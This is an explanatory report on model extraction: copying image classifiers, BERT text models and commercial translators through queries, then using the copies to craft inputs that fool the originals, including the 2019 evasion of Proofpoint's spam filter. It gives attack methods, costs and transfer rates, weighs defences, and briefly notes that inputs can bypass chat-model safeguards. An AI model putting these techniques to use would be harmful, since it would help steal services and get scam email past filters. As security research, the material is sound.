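The attack has its full white-box effect when s = 1, half of it when s = 0.75, and none when s = 0.5, the value that guessing would give. When s is below 0.5, the attack makes the original model more certain of the right answer. Someone who has the true weights, for example from a phone app, has s = 1.

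If a picture has 784 pixels, each weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.1, the white-box attack lowers the score by 0.784. If the surrogate has 75% of the signs right, 588 pixels push the score down and 196 push it up, so the score falls by 0.392. That is enough to change the answer for a picture that starts with a score of 0.3, but not for one that starts at 0.5. The attacker can fool the model on the second picture by raising ε to 0.13.

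In general, to have the same effect as in a white-box attack, the alteration has to be 1/(2s − 1) times as large. If real models behave like this, a closer copy should help most when the attacker has to keep the alterations small, since even a poor copy should work with large ones.

Real networks have weights of different sizes, so some pixels matter more than others. Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of surrogates with those of a digit model they had trained locally. The signs agreed more often than chance in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and agreement rose during training. Surrogates with lower transfer rates agreed with the digit model on fewer pixels.

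The surrogate and the target can be different kinds of model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that altered pictures transferred between neural networks, logistic regressions, decision trees and other types of classifier. A decision tree has no useful gradient because its answers change in jumps, but the attacker can use the gradient of a smooth surrogate instead.

### Whether closer copies transfer better

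The clearest test of the theory is an almost exact copy. Jagielski and colleagues built such copies of small networks with one hidden layer by calculating the weights instead of training a surrogate. Each hidden unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. If the copier changes the network's input steadily along a straight line, the network's scores change at a constant rate until a unit switches on or off, when the rate changes. The slopes before and after that point reveal the unit's weights.

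They then used the copies to alter pictures, and every altered picture they tried also fooled the original. This held for networks with 50,000 to 400,000 weights. The alterations to digits were at most 0.1, a third of the size Papernot and colleagues used.

Copying a network this way takes about 600,000 queries for the smallest of these networks and 4.8 million for the largest. At Amazon's 2016 price for a simple prediction, those queries would cost about $60 to $480. The method needs the network's raw scores to about 16 significant digits, and it stops working if the owner returns only labels. Jagielski and colleagues did not try the same alterations on rougher copies, so their result does not show how much of the 100% came from the extra fidelity.

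Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare rougher copies in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge*. They trained the surrogate on unlabelled pictures before sending any queries. In two of their schemes, called autoencoders, the surrogate learned to compress pictures and rebuild them. In the other two, SimCLR and MoCo, it learned to recognise when two altered pictures came from the same photograph. The table shows their results for copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph classifier. They measured fidelity and transfer with 2,000 queries per copy.

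| Scheme | Fidelity | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, ε = 0.06 | Transfer, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic autoencoder | 41.3% | 18.4% | 58.6% | 88.7% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 45.0% | 16.8% | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| SimCLR | 70.2% | 42.7% | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| MoCo | 76.4% | 44.0% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The pattern fits the linear calculation well. With the smallest alterations, images made using the two closer copies transferred to the original more than twice as often as images made using the other two. With the largest alterations, the transfer rates for all four copies were within about three percentage points of each other. By then the original was doing no better than random guessing, which is wrong 90% of the time with ten categories.

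Smaller differences in fidelity did not predict transfer. The denoising autoencoder produced a slightly closer copy than the basic one, but its altered pictures transferred less often at every size. MoCo and SimCLR had almost equal transfer despite a six-point gap in fidelity.

These copiers had the original model's training pictures but not their labels. In a second experiment on a similar task, Zhao and colleagues used unrelated photographs instead. The closer copies still did better, but at ε = 0.03 their transfer rates were only about 12%, against 8% for the autoencoders. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (2024) describes a method that sends queries from the uncertain regions between categories. Its copies also produced the most successful attacks, with fewer queries than earlier methods.

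Zhao and colleagues also copied four models that ran on live services, after telling the providers. Two belonged to Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, and filtered out pictures unsuitable for users or for the workplace. The other two ran on Microsoft's Azure, but the researchers had trained them on public pictures of traffic signs and flowers.

The copy of the workplace filter agreed with the original 95.1% of the time and cost $2.16 in query fees. That filter has only two answers, so a copy would often agree by chance. The best copy of Clarifai's other filter, which has five categories, reached 85.1% for $1.15. Agreement was only 47.2% on traffic signs, for $8, and 50.0% on flowers, for $3. The researchers showed that someone could copy a commercial filter cheaply, but they did not show that the copy would help anyone get past the original, because they sent no altered pictures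 to any of the four services.

Papernot and colleagues trained three surrogates of a traffic-sign model, and attacks prepared on the least accurate one transferred as well as the others or better. They concluded that accuracy and transfer have "no strong correlation". But in their results for digits, the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate across nine surrogate designs works out at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Much of this correlation comes from the surrogate that transferred best, which had the same design as the original, and the three that transferred worst, which lacked the convolutional layers that help a network to recognise shapes.

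Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared how the layers of many public image networks responded to the same pictures, rather than comparing the networks' answers, and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. For some attacks, a statistical model predicted the success of transferred pictures with more than 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. All pairs of networks scored between 0.32 and 0.57, so the study provides little evidence about a close copy, which would presumably score much higher.

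An attacker may not need to copy the whole model. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attempt to reproduce a classifier's behaviour on only some of its categories. With the same number of queries, the partial copy scored higher than a full one. Someone who wants a camera to misread stop signs could therefore concentrate on stop signs and the few signs that look like them.

### Models trained to resist altered pictures

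Owners can make a model harder to fool through adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with the correct labels to its training data. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) found that this can also make a model easier to copy. With 15,000 queries, surrogates agreed with an ordinary house-number classifier on 57.5% of test pictures and with adversarially trained ones on up to 65.8%. With 50,000 queries, the gap shrank to less than three percentage points.

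The copies also inherited some of the originals' resistance to altered pictures. Khaled and colleagues did not test whether pictures altered using a copy would fool the original. A closer copy should help the attacker, but the original is harder to fool, and their results do not show which effect is larger.

Papernot and colleagues had tested this on a smaller scale with digits. They trained one model on alterations of 0.15 and then attacked it with alterations of 0.4. Pictures designed with the model's own weights fooled it 43% of the time, but pictures designed on a surrogate fooled it 71% of the time. This was probably because the training had flattened the model's gradient close to each ordinary picture, so that it no longer pointed towards mistakes further away. The surrogate's gradient still pointed towards them because the surrogate had not been trained this way. In this case a copy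 was more useful than the true weights, at least for an attacker who took only one step.

Training on larger alterations worked much better. A model trained on alterations of 0.3 misread 1.3% of the pictures that the researchers had altered by 0.3 with a surrogate, and 10.3% of those altered by 0.4. An owner who hardens a model this way therefore has to guess how large an alteration an attacker will be willing to use.

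It is less clear whether a hardened model makes a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that it does. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened CIFAR-10 models by how well they resisted white-box attacks and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a surrogate. Resistance did not reliably predict how well attacks transferred. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack, and with only ten models even a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

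### What the copy adds over a public model

The transfer rates above do not measure how many attacks succeeded because of the theft. An attacker could train a surrogate on public pictures without querying the owner's model, and some of the altered pictures would still fool that model. This would be easy for handwritten digits, because MNIST is free to download with its labels. Papernot and colleagues focused on attackers without a large labelled collection, so they did not measure how well a surrogate trained on public labels would have worked against the three services.

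In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks prepared without a copy of the target model. They trained surrogates on public photographs of ten kinds of object, then used 180 combinations of surrogate and attack method to alter 200 photographs. They sent the resulting 36,000 pictures to four live services. On average, Google's service misclassified 23% of them, Baidu's 19%, Amazon's 7% and Alibaba's 6%.

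These rates are far below the 84% to 96% for digits, but the two studies are hard to compare because the live services were trained on much larger collections and return several labels for each picture. Amazon's service described a picture of a zero as "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", without naming the digit. Mao and colleagues therefore had to list acceptable labels for each kind of object and count a picture as misclassified if none of those labels appeared with enough confidence.

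They also tried changing every pixel at random, up or down by 0.1, until the result fooled the surrogate. This method uses only the surrogate's answers, not its gradient. Google misclassified 39% of these pictures, Baidu 37%, Alibaba 25% and Amazon 17%, all more than the averages above. Random changes would mostly cancel out in the linear model, but in a real network enough noise can apparently hide what is in the picture. Mao and colleagues found that the total change in a picture was closely related to how often the services misclassified it.

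This makes the results for digits harder to interpret. Papernot and colleagues used alterations three times as large and did not compare them with random alterations of the same size. Noise alone may therefore explain some of the 84% to 96%.

Mao and colleagues also found it difficult to say what makes one surrogate more similar to a service than another. Surrogates built from a model already trained on a large public collection were about five percentage points more accurate than the others. Attacks prepared on them were slightly less likely to make the services miss the right answer, but slightly more likely to make the services give the same wrong answer as the surrogate. Which surrogate is more similar may therefore depend on which kind of mistake the attacker wants.

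*DaST* (2020) compares a copy with a public-data surrogate more directly. The target was an example digit model running on Microsoft's Azure. When the service returned only labels, attacks prepared on the copy did much better than attacks prepared on networks trained on the public MNIST dataset. But making the copy took 20 million queries, compared with 800 to 6,400 for the 2016 attacks. At the $2 per thousand that Microsoft charged for the models Zhao and colleagues copied, 20 million queries would cost $40,000.

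A copy should help an attacker most when the task is unusual. Photographs of birds or cars are publicly available, as are models that recognise them. But a factory's private model for spotting faults in its own parts may have no public equivalent, so an attacker would have to learn about it from its outputs.

### What the copy adds over direct queries

An attacker can also work on the live service without a surrogate, by sending slightly different versions of a picture, noting how the answers change, and keeping the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) found that, on an Azure example model for digits, such attacks worked better than pictures designed on a separately trained network. The attacker can also see at once whether a picture has worked, and try again if it has not.

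Direct attacks have the disadvantage of usually needing new queries for every picture, while a copy has to be trained only once. Suppose a copy takes Q queries to train and has a transfer rate of t. The attacker then needs about Q + N/t queries to get N pictures past the original, counting each altered picture submitted as a query. A surrogate trained on public data needs N/g, where g is its own, probably lower, transfer rate. A direct attack that takes d queries per picture needs N·d.

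The next table compares the three, using Q = 800 and t = 89% from the attack on the digit model at Google, g = 23% from Mao and colleagues' average at Google's Cloud Vision, and d = 1,000 from NIST's rough upper figure for recent direct attacks. These figures come from different tasks, so the table only illustrates how the number of queries grows.

| Pictures the attacker wants misread | Queries with a copy | Queries with a public-data surrogate | Queries with a direct attack |
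|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 811 | 43 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,924 | 4,348 | 1,000,000 |

With these numbers, the copy takes fewer queries than a direct attack from the first picture on, and fewer than the public-data surrogate after about 250 pictures. If building the copy took 20 million queries, as in *DaST*, an attacker would need about 20,000 successful pictures before it saved queries over a direct attack, and more than six million before it saved queries over the public-data surrogate. A rough copy built with few queries may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a faithful one that takes many.

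The calculation treats all pictures alike and assumes that a failed attempt only uses up a query. An attacker trying to get one particular picture past a filter may not be able to swap it for an easier one, and a failed attempt may get the account closed. *SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, criticises researchers for reporting overall success rates without showing how success varies between examples and tasks. It also suggests that extraction may help attackers who already have some data and a pre-trained model. Such an attacker could start from a public model and use a few hundred queries to bring it closer to the original.

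### What the owner can see

An attacker's offline work on a copy leaves no trace in the owner's logs. The owner can see the queries that trained the surrogate and, perhaps months later, the finished pictures. An attacker who designs a thousand pictures and keeps the best ten sends only those ten.

Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on shifted versions of the same few digits, and a detector could look for such similar queries. But an attacker could spread 800 queries over ten accounts, and an honest customer might send 80 in a few minutes. A surrogate trained on public data needs no training queries to the target, so there are none to detect.

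This also makes the owner's loss hard to document. If a filter lets through an altered picture, the owner can see that the filter failed, but can't tell from the picture whether the sender designed it on a stolen copy or on a public model. To blame a theft, the owner would first have to link the sender to earlier queries used to train a copy. None of these studies estimates the financial cost of a misclassified picture.

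## Copying and then attacking text classifiers and translation services (2019–2021)

Papernot and colleagues trained surrogates that were good enough for attacking an image service but too inaccurate to replace it. Between 2019 and 2021, three groups of researchers copied text classifiers, question-answering models and commercial translators, and these copies of language models were often good enough for both uses. Estimated query fees ranged from $5 to $13,000 per copy. Two of the groups then used their copies to look for inputs that fooled the originals. Only the translators, from Google, Bing and Systran, were live products. The researchers had trained the other originals themselves, so no owner lost money on those.

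### Copying BERT models with nonsense

BERT is a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words in a large body of text and then released for free. A company that wants to sort customer complaints, for example, can add a small final layer to BERT and train it further on its own labelled examples. This takes far less data than training a model from scratch.

A copier can download BERT too, and Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) tested how much this helps in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. They built BERT models for four tasks and copied them without using any of the training data. Some of their queries were words picked at random, such as "circumstances meet via novel. tries 1963, Society", which the original model rated 99.45% positive. Others were Wikipedia passages with some words swapped. To make a question about a passage, they picked words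 from it at random, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark.

| Task | Queries | Fees | Original's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
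| Answer yes or no about a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | not tried | 72.7 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, but the third task also gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The $5 copy is poor value, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1. The fees are estimates based on Google Cloud's prices for analysing sentiment and names in text, because Google sold no service for the last three tasks.

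The sentiment model was the easiest to copy. With a tenth of the queries, which cost about $6, the copy was still right 89.6% of the time. Paying people to label the same number of sentences would cost about $200 to $270, assuming the three to four cents per label that Shafran and colleagues quote for photographs. If a paying customer also spends $50 on a programmer's time and running the copy costs nothing, copying breaks even with paying for the service at about 61,000 predictions.

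Hiding the probabilities barely affected the copied sentiment classifier, whose accuracy dropped from 91.4% to 91.3% when the original returned only "positive" or "negative". The same measure had made logistic regressions about 50 times as expensive to copy.

Nonsense queries work because the copier's BERT is already trained on English text and only has to learn the task. Krishna and colleagues also tried to copy the answer-finding model into a small network without pretraining. It scored 70.3 when trained on the original's answers to real questions, but only 54.0 when trained on its answers to the Wikipedia queries.

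The copies matched the originals less closely on strange inputs. The answer-finding copy's agreement with the original was 86.6 on real questions but 59.2 on new queries of the kind it had learned from. Randomness in training explains part of this gap, as it did for image models. Agreement among five models trained on the same data was 90.4 on real questions and 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries. Lower agreement on strange inputs could limit a copy's value to an attacker, but Krishna and colleagues did not test any attacks.

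### Copying three commercial translators

In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) made close copies of the English-to-German translation systems from Google, Bing and Systran. They sent each service about 4.5 million English sentences and trained a new model on the German translations it returned. This worked even though the services returned only translated sentences, without probabilities.

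They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that compares a machine's translation with a person's. It counts how many single words and runs of two, three and four words in the machine's translation also occur in the human version, and it penalises translations that are too short. If the human version is "the bank shut on Monday" and the machine writes "the bank closed on Monday", four of the five words and two of the four pairs match, but none of the longer runs do. The translation is fine but would score badly, which is why good translators often score only about 30 over a whole test set.

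On news articles, Google's service scored 32.0 and its copy 31.5, Bing's service scored 32.9 and its copy 32.4, and Systran's service scored 27.8 and its copy 27.6. The copies also did well on transcripts of talks, a kind of text they had not been trained on, where they trailed the services by at most 0.9 points.

The German copies may not have saved the copier much, because the English sentences came from a public collection that already includes human translations into German. A copier could have trained on those translations without sending any queries. The case for copying is stronger for Nepali to English, where Google's translator scored 22.1, the copy 22.0, and the best public system 15.1.

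Google's list price was $20 per million characters, so the queries for the German copy would have cost $12,803. Bing sold a $6,000 subscription for up to a billion characters, 359 million more than the copier needed. Systran published no price. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a copier could instead collect the translations from a free demonstration web page for about $10, the rent for 6,207 hours on the cheapest cloud computer. None of these figures includes the cost of training the copy.

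The 641 million characters in those queries would fill about 1,300 novels. At Google's price, copying would save money only for a customer who translated more than that, so it would suit a reseller better than most users. The $10 route changes the comparison less than it seems to, because someone willing to take translations from the free page can avoid paying without making a copy.

### Mistranslations that carry over

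An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word slightly. Wallace and colleagues got round this by using the lists of numbers with which a model represents words. If e(w) is the list for the word w, and g is the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to those numbers, the best replacement w′ is roughly the one that makes

(e(w′) − e(w)) · g

as small as possible. The estimate is unreliable for big jumps between words, so they tried the 50 most promising replacements at each position, kept the one that worked best, and repeated the process.

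They used this on the copies in two ways. In the first, they changed a few words so that one word in the translation became its opposite. In the second, they turned a sentence into gibberish that the copy still translated as the original sentence, so a meaningless input could produce an offensive or threatening output. They started from the same 200 sentences each time and sent the attacks that worked on a copy to the live service.

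| Attack | Service | Worked on the copy | Transfer rate | Worked on both, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite word | Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Opposite word | Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Opposite word | Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Gibberish | Google | 88.0% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Gibberish | Bing | 90.5% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Gibberish | Systran | 91.0% | 11.0% | 10% |

In one hand-picked example, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help made Google's translator write "22°C", a pleasant spring day.

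Wallace and colleagues also tested attacks prepared without a copy, which most of the image studies did not do. They trained a translator on the public German collection and used it to prepare the attacks. These transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as about half the rate for the copy. That fits the copy's 17.5% rate for gibberish, so roughly half of those successes would have happened without any theft.

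An attacker who wants to minimize queries would not make a copy just for this purpose. Getting 100 bad translations out of Google would take about 570 attempts with the copy and 1,140 with the public-data model. Because training the copy took 4.5 million queries, it would save queries overall only after some 790,000 bad translations. Someone who already has a copy for other reasons can use it for the better attacks with almost no extra effort.

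Some attacks worked on nearly any sentence. When Wallace and colleagues added the German word "Siehe" ("see") seven times to the end of a sentence, Systran's translation had almost nothing in common with its usual one, with a BLEU score of 5.5 between the two. Adding seven random word fragments instead left the score at about 60. A different phrase made Bing omit that phrase and everything after it from the translation in 76 of 100 tests. Someone could use such a phrase to hide part of a message from a reader who relies on the translation. These effects are much stronger than those in the table, but the researchers tested each on only one service and did not look for similar phrases with the public-data model.

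Mistranslations can do serious harm. Wallace and colleagues mention a man whom police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them", though no attacker caused that error. The researchers reported their own findings to the three companies, deleted the copies, and harmed no users.

### Typing errors that fool a classifier

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021), He, Lyu and colleagues combined the two earlier approaches. They trained BERT models to rate Trustpilot and Yelp reviews and to sort news stories and blog posts by topic. They copied each model by querying it with text from other sources, either Amazon reviews or articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. In *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (2021), a follow-up with the same data, Chen, He and colleagues checked how much these queries overlapped with the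 test texts. At most 2.6% of the five-word phrases in any test set also appeared in the queries, so the copies' good results did not come simply from having seen the test texts.

To attack a model, He and colleagues used the copy's gradient to find the words that most affected the copy's answer, then put typing errors in those words that a person could still read past. The table gives results for copies made with as many queries as the original had training texts, except for the last column, which shows how well the attacks transferred to the original when the copy was made with five times as many queries.

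| Texts | Queries | Fees at Google's rate | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer rate | Transfer rate, 5× queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 85.5% | 85.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 520,000 | $520 | 95.6% | 94.1% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| News stories | 112,000 | $112 | 94.5% | 90.5% | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | $7 | 97.1% | 88.2% | 64.9% | 76.5% |

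IBM's rate was three times Google's. An attacker could spend less on copying some of the models. With a tenth of the queries, the Yelp copy was still 92.4% accurate, but the blog copy was only 36.8% accurate.

He and colleagues report that, in the best case, their attack was more than twice as effective as "black-box" methods, which find the important words by trying changes and watching the answers. The success of the black-box methods changed with the number of queries used to make the copy, which suggests that the researchers ran them on the copy too. The difference therefore reflects the value of having gradients, not the value of stealing the model. The study also has no test with a model trained on public reviews.

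As with the altered digits, the rates may also include texts that the original model would have got wrong without any alteration. It would get about one in seven Trustpilot reviews wrong.

The design of the copy mattered much more for attacks than for accuracy. On news stories, 47.5% of attacks transferred when the original and the copy both used the small version of BERT. A copy of the same original that used the large version was slightly more accurate, at 90.7% compared with 90.5%, but only 37.2% of attacks transferred. Small copies of models based on two other public language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, were 89% to 90% accurate, with transfer rates from 27.7% to 36.4%. An attacker therefore does better by guessing which model the owner started from, while someone who only wants the service can pick whichever public model works best. Krishna and colleagues, for example, got a better copy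 of their BERT answer-finder by starting from XLNet.

He et al. suggest that a competitor could use these attacks to collect a rival model's mistakes and advertise them, but they give no example of anyone doing so.

### The three studies compared

| | Krishna and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | BERT models for four language tasks | Google, Bing and Systran translators | BERT classifiers of reviews, news and blogs |
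| Live products? | No | Yes | No |
| Queries per copy | 9,427 to 471,350 | About 4.5 million for German | 7,098 to 520,000 in the main tests |
| Query fees at list price | $5 to $516 | $6,000 to $12,803 | $7 to $520 |
| Copy's score as a share of the original's | 88% to 98% | 98% to 99% on news | 91% to nearly 100% |
| Transfer rate | Not tested | 11% to 23% | 36% to 65% |
| Transfer rate without a copy | Not tested | 8.8% (Google) | Not tested |

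The classifiers were probably easier to fool than the translators for two reasons. The original classifiers and the copies in the study by He and colleagues both started from BERT, so they shared much of their structure and early training. The classifiers also had only two to ten possible answers to a damaged sentence, while an attack on a translator had to produce one particular wrong word or keep a whole sentence unchanged.

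None of the three studies measured sales lost to a copied model. Wallace et al. and Chen et al. both cite Google's 2011 complaint that Bing was copying its search results as evidence that theft happens in practice. Microsoft denied the accusation. The dispute was about a search engine's output, and neither group gives a figure for Google's loss.

### What the defences cost

An owner could try to recognise nonsense queries and answer them at random. Krishna and colleagues trained a filter that distinguished real queries from Wikipedia-based ones about 99% of the time. Like the filter for unrelated photographs, it does little to stop a copier who sends ordinary text, as He and colleagues did. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) argues for examining a series of requests together, since each query in an extraction attack can look harmless on its own.

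Krishna and colleagues also tested watermarking, in which the owner gives wrong answers to a few queries and keeps a list of them. If a suspect model repeats those answers, it probably learned from the owner's model. In a test on comparing sentences, they falsified one answer in a thousand. A copy trained on these answers repeated 53% of the false ones, while a copy trained without the watermark gave the same wrong answers 3% of the time. Watermarking does not prevent copying, but it could help an owner prove it. It works only if the owner can query the suspect model, so it would be more useful against a reseller than against someone who keeps the copy private.

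Wallace and colleagues also proposed a defence for translation services. The service writes 100 alternative translations, discards those too far from its first choice, and returns the one that would most misdirect a copy's training. In one test on their own models, this lowered the copy's BLEU score from 34.5 to 32.7 and the original's from 34.6 to 33.8. At its strongest, the defence also cut the transfer rate for gibberish from 38% to 27%. Two models trained on separate halves of the same data had a transfer rate of 11.5% without any copying, so the defence removed about 40% of the increase due to copying. The owner must produce 100 translations for each one it sells, and honest customers get slightly worse translations.

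He et al. found that returning only the label, without probabilities, protected against attacks better than against copying. The copies lost between 0.4 and 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, while the success rate of attacks transferred from the copies to the original fell by 8 to 15 points. The original stayed as accurate as before. Making the probabilities more even, so that the model seemed less certain, instead raised the attacks' success rate on all four kinds of text.

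Adding random noise to the probabilities worked only when it reduced accuracy more than any owner would accept. At the highest setting, transfer rates fell to between 17% and 33%, but the blog classifier's accuracy dropped from 97.1% to 62.2%. Its copy was right 81.8% of the time, so a thief would have had a better service than the paying customers. The same happened with the other three models, probably because the noise differed in direction from query to query and largely cancelled out in training.

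### Newer text models

Chen and colleagues found that a copy can also expose people whose data was used for training. They used the copy's internal representation of a text to infer private details such as the writer's age and gender. Such a leak could lead to costs for an owner that had promised to protect its users' data, even if it lost no customers. The experiments were again simulations on public data.

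Later copiers have often taken only one skill from a large model. In *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained much smaller models on the answers of OpenAI's commercial models to programming tasks. After they filtered out bad answers, the copies did about 10% better than the originals on average. They also used a copy to look for altered code that OpenAI's models would handle wrongly, and found up to 9.5% more examples than existing methods did, a modest gain but one measured on a live product. *JudgeStealer* (2026) targets the ability to grade other models' answers.

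Attacks also use fewer queries than before. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests attacks with a budget of about 1,000 queries. One of them starts from three questions and generates the rest, partly as follow-ups to the answers it receives. So few queries would make little difference to the owner's revenue from fees and would be hard to spot among ordinary traffic.

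Evidence on attacks has grown more slowly. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that copies of language models tend to share the original's weaknesses to altered inputs. But *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and Xu, 2026) still describes attacks that transfer between text models as little studied and often weak. Researchers have also found that some inputs designed on one language model get past the safeguards of another company's chat model, which can happen without anyone stealing a model.

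## Evading Proofpoint's email filter with a copied model (2019)

Getting past a spam filter is more useful to most criminals than producing mistranslations like those of Wallace and colleagues, because the filter blocks attempts to steal passwords and money. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code for copying part of a commercial email filter and using the copy to evade the original. Theirs is probably the best-documented attack of this kind on a security product.

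Landers and Pearce both worked for Silent Break Security, a consultancy that tests companies' defences by attacking them. They presented the work on 7 September 2019 at DerbyCon, a security conference, in a talk called *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019).

### Scores in the message headers

Proofpoint's Email Protection examines incoming messages before they reach an organisation's mail server. Its MLX engine estimates how likely a message is to be spam. The product wrote MLX's scores into the message's headers, the technical lines that email programs normally hide. Customers mostly used the scores to see how the filter had judged a message.

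Outsiders could also read the scores, depending on how a customer had set up its mail system, according to Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020). If someone wrote to an address that did not exist, the filter might score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server, which would return it with the scores still in its headers. The sender therefore got the model's output without having an account or paying a fee.

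Pearce later joined Microsoft and described the work on a company podcast, *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*. To get training data, the pair sent a public collection of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, through the filter and kept the score it returned for each email.

Proofpoint's filter gave each message several scores. According to *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, the researchers checked which scores rose and fell together and picked one, "mlxlogscore", that tracked the others. It generally ran from 1 to 999, and a higher score meant a safer message.

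They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in a message, ignoring their order. The network could not distinguish "the bank paid the client" from "the client paid the bank". The copy also could not learn from anything outside the text, such as the sender's reputation.

Pearce and Landers used the copy mainly to find which words affected a message's score. If the copy predicts a score of 300 for a message, and 450 after the attacker deletes one word, that word lowers the predicted score by 150 points. Testing each word on the live filter would require sending an email and waiting for a reply, while the copy gives a score immediately. They used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

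### Whether the messages got through

MITRE describes these emails as bypassing the live system, but its formal record of the flaw, *CVE-2019-20634*, describes them only as receiving better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails", without stating that any were delivered. The record was published in March 2020 in CVE, a public list of numbered software flaws.

Proofpoint replied that mlxlogscore is an intermediate result, which the product does not use directly to block spam, so a message could get a better score and still end up in the spam folder. Neither MITRE nor Proofpoint reports how many messages the researchers tested, what share of them arrived, or how many would have arrived without the copy. The case shows that someone could copy part of a live security product and influence its scores, but the copy's contribution to successful attacks is unknown.

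Proofpoint also argued that few customers were at much risk. MLX filters only spam, while other parts of the product handle viruses and malware. The company updates its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also use a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time for each recipient. If scores do differ between recipients, a copy trained on returned mail would poorly predict which emails reach a particular employee. The researchers modelled only MLX, so they did not test this. The five-minute updates would help less if they mostly add rules for new spam without changing the scores of ordinary words.

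The official severity rating is 3.7 out of 10, which counts as low. It assumes a small leak of confidential information and no effect on the system's integrity, so it hardly reflects the harm to someone who opens a scam email. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", a category for programming mistakes, although the researchers had only learned from scores that the product was designed to produce.

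### What Proofpoint changed, and who bore the risk

Proofpoint told customers to make the filter reject mail for nonexistent addresses, so that their servers would not return it with the scores attached. Customers could also remove the scores from the headers, which the company said would not make the filter less effective. Removing them would inconvenience honest users less than hiding probabilities does in most paid services, since people do not need a spam score to read their email. Neither measure stops someone with a mailbox behind the filter from seeing which test messages arrive and using those results to build a cruder copy.

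Proofpoint reported no financial loss. The copy displaced no sales because it could not replace the product. It predicted one score from a message's words and received no information about new threats. The known harm to Proofpoint was the work of responding and the free configuration checks it offered to worried customers.

A copied filter can harm the owner's customers more than the owner. Suppose a company receives 10,000 scam emails a year and its filter stops 99% of them, so 100 reach the staff. If one in a hundred of those succeeds, at a cost of $5,000 each, the company loses $5,000 a year. If an attacker uses a copy of the filter to raise the share that gets through from 1% to 3%, the loss triples to $15,000. The filter's owner still collects its subscription fee, and loses money only if the customer finds out and leaves or demands compensation.

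Emails prepared on one copy may also get past the filter for many customers if they all use the same model. The owner could make the filter stricter, but it would then block more legitimate mail.

Pearce and Landers published their scored messages along with the code, so a later attacker could have trained a copy without sending Proofpoint any email. There is no public evidence that anyone did so to commit a crime. MITRE lists the case as an "exercise", its label for tests by researchers, rather than an "incident". On the 2021 podcast, Pearce said that attacks on machine learning were not really "on the radar of attackers" and that widespread abuse had yet to appear.

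Proofpoint later sponsored a Harvey Mudd College student project, *Defending NLP Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), which tested the company's email classifiers on messages altered to fool them but still readable to people. In June 2026, Proofpoint (2026) published a description of its detection models that omits how it trains them, "to protect proprietary detection methods". Withholding those details would not have prevented the 2019 copy, because making it required only the scores.

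### Cylance and other security products

A few weeks before the DerbyCon talk, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, got past an antivirus program without training a copy of its model. The program, made by BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, ran on customers' computers and included the model. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers took the product apart and called its scoring code from a small program they had written. This let them score any file with the real model as often as they liked.

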